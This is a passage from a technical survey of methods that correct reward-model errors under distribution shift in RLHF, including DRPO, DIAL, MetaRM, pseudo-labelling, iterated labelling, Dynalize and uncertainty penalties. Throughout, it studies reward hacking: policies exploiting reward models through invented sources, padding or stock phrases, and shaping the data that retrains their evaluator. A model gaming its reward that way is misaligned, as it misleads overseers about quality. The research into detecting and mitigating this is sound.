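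The doubly robust estimator converges faster than kernel mean matching in the intermediate case, where the kernel's functions approximate the labelling rule at a polynomial rate with smoothness $\theta$. The error of the average shrinks like $n^{-\theta/(2\theta+2)}$ instead of $n^{-\theta/(2\theta+4)}$. With $\theta = 2$, halving the error takes 8 times as much data instead of 16. Reaching the better rate requires a regularization strength that depends on $\theta$, which is unknown in practice, but a default setting does no worse than kernel mean matching. In the slowest case, which may well apply to labellers' preferences, the two methods converge at the same rate.

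In simulations with ten-dimensional inputs, the combined method had the lowest error in four of six settings. Its largest advantage over kernel mean matching, about 4%, occurred with only 50 labelled examples. On a medical dataset, classifiers trained with the combined method had the lowest test error in five of six comparisons.

To train a classifier, Lam and colleagues apply the same formula to the loss instead of the label. We can write this out for preference pairs. Let $z$ be the first response's score minus the second's, let $\ell$ be 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be another model's prediction of the probability that it wins. The Bradley-Terry loss is $\log(1+e^z) - \ell z$, and the doubly robust version is

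$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\log(1+e^{z}) - g\,z\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\hat w\,(g - \ell)\,z\big]$$

The first term trains the reward model on the current policy's unlabelled pairs, with the predictions $g$ in place of labels. The second uses the labelled pairs to correct errors in $g$. If either $g$ or the weights are correct, the sum equals the expected loss under the current policy for every setting of the reward model's parameters.

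This objective would need care with a large reward model. If $g$ comes from the old reward model, the first term reproduces the old scores, and any improvement must come from the weighted term. The weighted term is also linear in $z$, so a flexible network could lower it without limit by pushing the scores of labelled pairs further apart, as long as its scores on the new pairs stayed the same. The penalty on large parameters in Lam and colleagues' kernel models prevents this.

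Most theory on doubly robust training is asymptotic. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) addresses finite samples and notes that ordinary weighted training is very sensitive to errors in the estimated density ratio.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) introduces doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without needing numerical grades. DRPO estimates the probability that people would prefer the current policy's response to one from the initial policy, then adjusts the policy to raise that probability, with the usual KL penalty.

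The estimate needs a preference model $\hat g(x,y,y')$, which predicts the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and a density ratio $\hat w$. For a labelled pair $y_1, y_2$ from the initial policy, with $\ell = 1$ if $y_1$ won and 0 otherwise, the contribution to the estimate is

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \frac12\big(\hat w(y_1) - \hat w(y_2)\big)\big(\ell - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)$$

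The first term compares fresh responses from the current policy with the two labelled ones. The second term raises the estimate when the response the current policy favours wins more often than predicted.

In the two-reply example, suppose labellers prefer a detailed reply to a brief one 60% of the time, but the preference model predicts 80%. Replies of the same kind are equally good. The current policy's true win rate against the initial policy is 56%, but the preference model alone estimates 68%. Only mixed pairs, with one detailed and one brief reply, contribute to the correction, because the two ratios cancel in same-kind pairs. Mixed pairs make up 32% of the data, and each contributes ½ × (4 − 0.25) × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.375 on average. The total correction is −0.12, which lowers the estimate from 68% to the true 56%.

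The estimator never multiplies the two responses' ratios together, because the opponent always comes from the initial policy. If the log ratios are normally distributed, the variance therefore grows roughly like $e^{2K}$ at a divergence of $K$ nats, rather than $e^{4K}$ as it does with weights on whole pairs. But the estimate only measures how the current policy compares with the initial policy, not how well a reward model ranks two of the current policy's own responses.

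Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate is consistent if either the preference model or the model of the initial policy is correct. If both become accurate fast enough, it also reaches the lowest error that any well-behaved estimator can have in large samples. That lowest error itself depends on the density ratios, so it grows with drift. For the trained policy, they bound the shortfall from the best available win rate by a constant times

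$$\beta + \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + \frac{v}{n} + \Big\|\frac{\hat\pi_0}{\pi_0} - 1\Big\|\,\big\|\hat g - g^*\big\|$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $\hat\pi_0$ is the estimated initial policy, and $g^*$ is the true preference probability. The last term is again a product. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the corresponding bound for PPO contains the full error of the reward model, and the one for DPO contains the full error of the initial policy. If both errors are 0.1, their product is only 0.01. These are upper limits, so a smaller one doesn't prove that DRPO produces a better policy.

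The bounds also require the density ratio to stay below a constant for every policy under consideration. This constant is at least $e^K$ and is absorbed into the bounds' leading factor. In practice, Xu and colleagues clip large ratios to keep training stable. Clipping makes the ratio wrong for the responses whose probability has risen most under the policy, so the estimate for these responses depends mainly on the preference model.

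They tested the double guarantee on generated film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences and the true win rate was 68.1%. To spoil the preference model, they replaced its predictions with random numbers. To spoil the density ratio, they used a base model without fine-tuning as the initial policy. Over 500 simulations, the error fell as the data grew if either part was correct, and was close to zero with 1,500 pairs if both were. With both wrong, the error barely fell beyond 800 pairs. Random predictions are a severe fault, but they don't overrate any particular kind of response. When a policy has exploited a preference model, the model's errors are concentrated in the responses that the policy is most likely to produce.

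GPT-4o judged the results of full training runs. On summarization, where the available model of the initial policy was inaccurate, DRPO beat both PPO and DPO. It also won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. On a dialogue dataset with noisy labels, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and performed about as well as DPO, while a version with a more general preference model did best. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, DRPO performed about as well as the variants of DPO that allow for noisy labels.

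Xu and colleagues show that the method can compensate for a wrong preference model or a wrong account of where the data came from. Their main experiments evaluate one fixed policy or compare finished ones, so they don't show how the estimate behaves as drift increases. The GSM8K results come closer to testing this. There, the doubly robust estimate's bias stayed low, but its variance grew too large for the estimate to be useful.

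## Adapting a reward model without weights

Weighting fails when the labelled data contain almost no responses like the current policy's. The alternative is to train the reward model on the current policy's own responses. Some methods use these responses without labels, which avoids the expense of labelling but provides no information about how people would judge them. Others collect new labels, which reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it.

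### Matching the features of old and new responses

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model to represent old and new responses alike, so that what it learned from the old ones carries over. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output called a critic to the reward model's network. Each training step has three parts:

1. The critic learns to give high numbers to labelled responses and low numbers to unlabelled ones, using the network's embedding of each. A penalty keeps the critic's slope close to one.
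2. The network changes its embeddings to shrink the gap between the critic's two averages.
3. The network and its reward output minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled pairs.

The gap estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the embeddings of one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group. For two distributions of embeddings $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]$$

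where $f$ ranges over functions whose slope never exceeds one. This distance stays moderate even when two policies barely overlap. In the response-length example, moving the mean from 100 to 300 words gives a distance of 200 words, while the mean squared weight is about 9 million.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model on four kinds of shift. The table shows accuracy on the new data, except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with human scores.

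| Labelled data | New data | Labelled data only | DIAL | Trained on labels for the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answers | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formally rewritten posts | Original internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten safety examples | Full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student essays | Full essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

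DIAL did as well as new labels on the translations but closed only 14% of the gap on the essays. Translation suits the method because it changes the language of the answers but not the mix of good and bad ones, whereas reinforcement learning is meant to change that mix.

### How matching can hide an exploit

In the earlier example, the policy raises the share of answers with an invented source from 1% to 30%. If labellers had noticed invented sources and marked them down, the old labels would be correct. But if DIAL also made the old and current distributions of embeddings identical, embeddings found only in old answers with invented sources could account for at most 1% of the current policy's answers. At least 29 of every 30 current answers with an invented source would then share embeddings with old honest answers and receive the same scores.

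The same thing happens when the policy improves. If the share of good answers rises from 50% to 80%, exact matching gives at least 30 of every 80 new good answers the same embeddings as old bad answers.

In practice the match is only partial, because Wu and Choudhury give the distance a weight of 0.01 and the Bradley-Terry loss rises when features that help to rank the labelled pairs are removed. But in the example, only about 2% of the labelled pairs contain exactly one answer with an invented source, so removing the features that detect invented sources would raise the loss only slightly.

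Their error bound does not rule out this failure. If the reward model's slope is at most $K$, the bound is

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on labelled data} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where the error is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response. The proof takes for granted that winners and losers occupy the same positions in both datasets. This need not hold for embeddings, because two responses with the same embedding can deserve different scores. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the problem with a task in which the model must pick the odd one out. If the labelled lists contain fruit and one vegetable, and the new lists contain vegetables and one fruit, the network can align the two foods and still learn the wrong rule, "not fruit". Across 20 other combinations of food categories, DIAL usually helped, raising average accuracy from 32% to 56%, where chance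 is 20%.

They also tried DIAL during PPO, on 227 prompts that sound dangerous, though some are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward was whether the policy correctly complied or refused. After each of 20 passes through the prompts, they sampled one response per prompt and adapted the reward model to these responses. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out prompts. This is encouraging, but they had no control that continued training the reward model on the old pairs alone. A choice between complying and refusing also leaves little room for exploits such as padding.

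### Meta-learning for shifted responses

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning*, start from a different symptom. As the policy trains, the reward model's scores for its responses to the same prompt become more alike. Their method tries to spread the scores out again while preserving the preferences in the old pairs. An earlier version, *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), measures the spread over $k$ responses $s_1,\dots,s_k$ from the current policy as

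$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big)$$

Each training step first moves the parameters $\theta$ a little in the direction that increases $J$, which gives temporary parameters $\theta'$. It then calculates the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on the old labelled pairs at $\theta'$ and applies that gradient to the original $\theta$. This is meant to make the reward model learn more from the old pairs that also help it separate the new responses.

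The method assumes that the features that separate the old pairs also rank the new responses correctly. $J$ does not test this assumption, because the absolute value discards the sign of each difference. If the reward model scores a worse response 0.1 above a better one, widening the gap to 0.5 increases $J$. Because $\sigma$ is steepest at zero, the gradient is largest for near ties, where the evidence for the reward model's ranking is weakest. If scores have converged because the responses are similar in quality, spreading them out only exaggerates trivial differences.

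It's also unclear why these steps should increase the spread. In a simple model with a single best setting, training ends when $\theta'$ reaches that setting. The parameters it keeps, $\theta$, are then one step back, in the direction of less spread. Dou and colleagues nevertheless measured a wider spread of scores after training.

They alternated reward-model and policy training for several rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and no new labels. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to the supervised fine-tuned model on 100 prompts, with ties not counted as wins.

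| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 64% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | | | 72% |

Performance on each task peaked in the third or fourth round and then declined. With 100 prompts, a single drop of 5 or 6 points could be chance, but performance fell on all three tasks, and human evaluators saw the decline too. On the dialogue data, the reward-model score kept rising in the fourth round, so it did not reveal the decline. Dou and colleagues rely on GPT-4 or human judges to decide when to stop.

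The best round also beat ordinary PPO, winning 65% of helpfulness comparisons and losing 5%. But this comparison does not separate the effect of meta-learning from the effect of the extra rounds of policy training.

### Pseudo-labels from agreement

A pseudo-label is a label that a model supplies in place of a person. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, create pseudo-labels from the policy's agreement with itself. After an ordinary round of RLHF, they proceed as follows:

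1. The policy generates ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts.
2. A smaller language model groups responses that mean the same thing.
3. If the largest group contains at least five responses, the old reward model picks its highest-scoring member as the winner. The loser is a random response from another group.
4. A new reward model trains on the human and synthetic pairs together, and a new policy trains from the supervised model against it.

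Majority voting assumes that the most common answer is the best one. For a question with one right answer and one tempting wrong one, this works while the policy is usually right. The wrong answer wins a majority of ten samples on 5% of attempts if the policy gives it 30% of the time, and on 85% of attempts if the policy gives it 70% of the time. A policy that has learned a mistake therefore produces confident labels in favour of it, and the new reward model trained on those labels reinforces the mistake.

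The old reward model's preferences also carry over, because it chooses the winner within the largest group. Preferred responses averaged 510 characters and rejected ones 449. Open-ended prompts tend to drop out because their responses rarely agree, as with ten short biographies of a famous scientist. The method therefore adds few labels for tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically.

The pseudo-labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator 59% of the time. Even so, the method raised the win rate against a reference model from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2%. With human preference data and human evaluation, the win rate rose from 55.1% to 57.4%, a difference that could be due to chance on 805 prompts.

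Much of this gain may not depend on agreement. In an ablation, the old reward model alone labelled random pairs of the policy's responses. Of these labels, 56% were right, and the win rate was 48.9%, which still represents more than half of the improvement. Retraining and a second policy run may therefore help by themselves, as moving the KL reference did in the experiments on Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling.

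Lang and colleagues also tried a version without pseudo-labels. It treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same content and trains the network to keep what they share and discard the rest. Its win rate was 49.1%. This method carries the same risk as DIAL, since a reward model has to rank responses to the same prompt by their differences.

### What unlabelled responses leave open

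Suppose the current policy has adopted a habit that appears in none of the labelled responses. Two groups of labellers could agree about every old pair, but one could like the habit and the other dislike it. A method that uses only the old labels and the new responses produces the same reward model for both groups, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. This applies to all three methods above and to importance weighting.

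Such a method can still work when the new responses resemble old ones in the ways that matter to labellers, as translated answers do. Otherwise, people or another model must supply the missing information.

### Repeated rounds of labelling

Iterated RLHF collects labels for the current policy's responses, retrains the reward model, optimizes the policy again and repeats. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of doing this over four rounds. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled one new pair of responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. They ran nearly all settings with eight random seeds.

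Reward models trained on every round's pairs produced higher gold scores than those trained only on the latest pairs or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The advantage was clearest at divergences of 50 to 200 nats, far beyond the range where importance weights are usable. Past about 200 nats, gold scores were negative for the first-round policies but stayed positive for policies from later rounds, however the data was combined.

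More data explains part of the improvement. By the fourth round, the combined dataset held 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. But training only on the latest 1,000 pairs also clearly improved on the first round, which had the same amount of data, so labels from a more recent policy must have helped too.

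Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover once they had overoptimized. Their outputs became less varied, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting and final parameters gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting may also explain why old data remain useful, since the policy passes through its earlier behaviour again as it trains.

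Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Keeping all the data doesn't require extra labels, but training the reward model takes more compute each round. Over four rounds, the training sets total 10,000 pairs instead of 4,000. Averaging 70-million-parameter reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one.

### Exploits that return after retraining

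In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model that supplied new labels also measured success. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reward models trained on human preferences and measured quality with separate benchmarks. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on clinical counselling and creative writing. In both tasks, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

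Their remedy, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one written penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list, and the policy trains on

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

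where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled response triggers it.

| | Counselling: best score | Counselling: late average | Writing: best score | Writing: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The late averages cover steps 150 to 200. Dynalize reached a higher peak in both tasks and declined less afterwards. However, it can penalize a habit only after the policy has begun to show it, and only if the language model that writes the penalties classifies it as undesirable.

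Baldo and colleagues then tested whether the list of exploits could repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 pairs from the counselling run, in which the winning response triggered no penalty and the losing response triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so training examples and retrained. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits Dynalize discovered in a run with this reward model were new.

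This is a serious objection to the idea that a reward model needs only the right extra examples. But the experiment tested one round of retraining, and no person labelled the new pairs. The winners also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so any bias missing from the list could pass into the new training data. New human labels on randomly chosen pairs might have corrected more.

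The two sets of results are compatible. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduces overoptimization, with diminishing gains, and Baldo and colleagues found that it does not stop the policy from finding other errors.

### When the policy shapes its evaluator's data

In the feedback loop that Gauthier and colleagues describe, the reward model can keep making errors even when the labels in every round are correct. By the time retraining lowers the scores of overrated responses, the policy has already moved into other regions where the reward model has had little training and again overrates responses.

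They work out what a policy would maximize if it took its effect on retraining into account:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \bar g\cdot \mathcal{I}(x,y)$$

Here $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters, and $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is how much they would change if the response had slightly more weight in the next training set. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of change that would raise the policy's average score. Standard algorithms leave out the second term. With a squared-error reward model and some simplifications, that term becomes

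$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2$$

where $U$ is the true quality. It lowers the reward of overrated responses, especially those whose scores would change most after retraining. Since $U$ is unknown, Gauthier and colleagues estimate the term from the change in a response's score between two successive reward models. If retraining lowers a score from 2.0 to 1.4, the estimate is −0.6, multiplied by a chosen constant.

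They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 updates, then compared answers to 817 questions designed to elicit false statements. A version of the correction that used the true preferences beat standard iterated training in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. The practical version, which used only successive reward models, won 55% of its non-tied comparisons, but almost half of its comparisons were ties. Each result comes from one run, in which training responses were at most 32 tokens long and only the last layer of the reward model was trained. The "true" preferences came from a frozen Llama model and depended on the probability it assigned to each response, so they may have favoured staying close to the initial policy.

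In a smaller simulation, the standard method failed badly when the reward model had 32 units in each of its two hidden layers, but using 256 units largely solved the problem. Keeping all past training data also helped the small reward model approach the best result, while keeping only the latest 500 examples did not help consistently. Wolf and colleagues also found that old data are worth keeping. But exploits still appeared when Baldo and colleagues kept their original training set, so old data aren't always enough.

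### Costs and sources of information

The table compares the methods at the scale of the experiments described above.

| Method | New human labels | Main extra computation | What it adds about unfamiliar responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | None | A critic, and more reward-model training after each pass of policy training | Which features have become more common |
| Meta-learning | None | Several responses per prompt, an extra gradient per step and repeated policy runs | Which responses the reward model scores alike |
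| Pseudo-labels | None | 200,000 responses to generate and group, plus a second policy run | Which answers the policy gives most often |
| Rounds of labelling | 1,000 pairs per round (simulated in the experiment) | A new reward model and policy run per round | How labellers judge them |
| Evolving penalties | None | A judge that reads about 100,000 responses in 200 steps | How another language model judges them |

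Only the methods in the last two rows add new judgements of quality. Labels are expensive, but they can correct an error that no language model would detect. Evolving penalties can adjust within a few training steps, while a round of labelling usually starts only after a whole policy run has finished.

### Penalties on uncertain scores

A developer who cannot correct the reward model can still make the policy avoid responses whose scores are uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible scores and derives the reward that the policy should maximize. One derivation assumes that an adversary can make the distribution more pessimistic, but pays a price $\tau$ for each nat of KL divergence from the original. The worst case is then

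$$r_{\text{eff}}(x,y) = -\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

where the average is over the possible scores $r$. For a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. A very large $\tau$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the lowest possible score. The formula thus connects three common ways of combining an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models: averaging their scores, subtracting a penalty for disagreement, and taking the minimum.

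Suppose three reward models all score one response 2, and score another 1, 2 and 4.5. The second response has the higher average, 2.5 to 2. But with $\tau = 1$, its effective reward is only 1.76, so the policy prefers the first.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of caution helps. Wolf and colleagues gave the policy the lowest score from the reward models of all rounds so far. With 160-million-parameter reward models, the results came close to those from combining all the data. But the penalty depends on disagreement between the reward models. If they all learned from the same labels that longer answers are better, they may overrate padding by the same amount, and the penalty will be zero. The penalty also falls on good responses that are unfamiliar, so the policy produces fewer of them and labellers have fewer chances to confirm that they are good.
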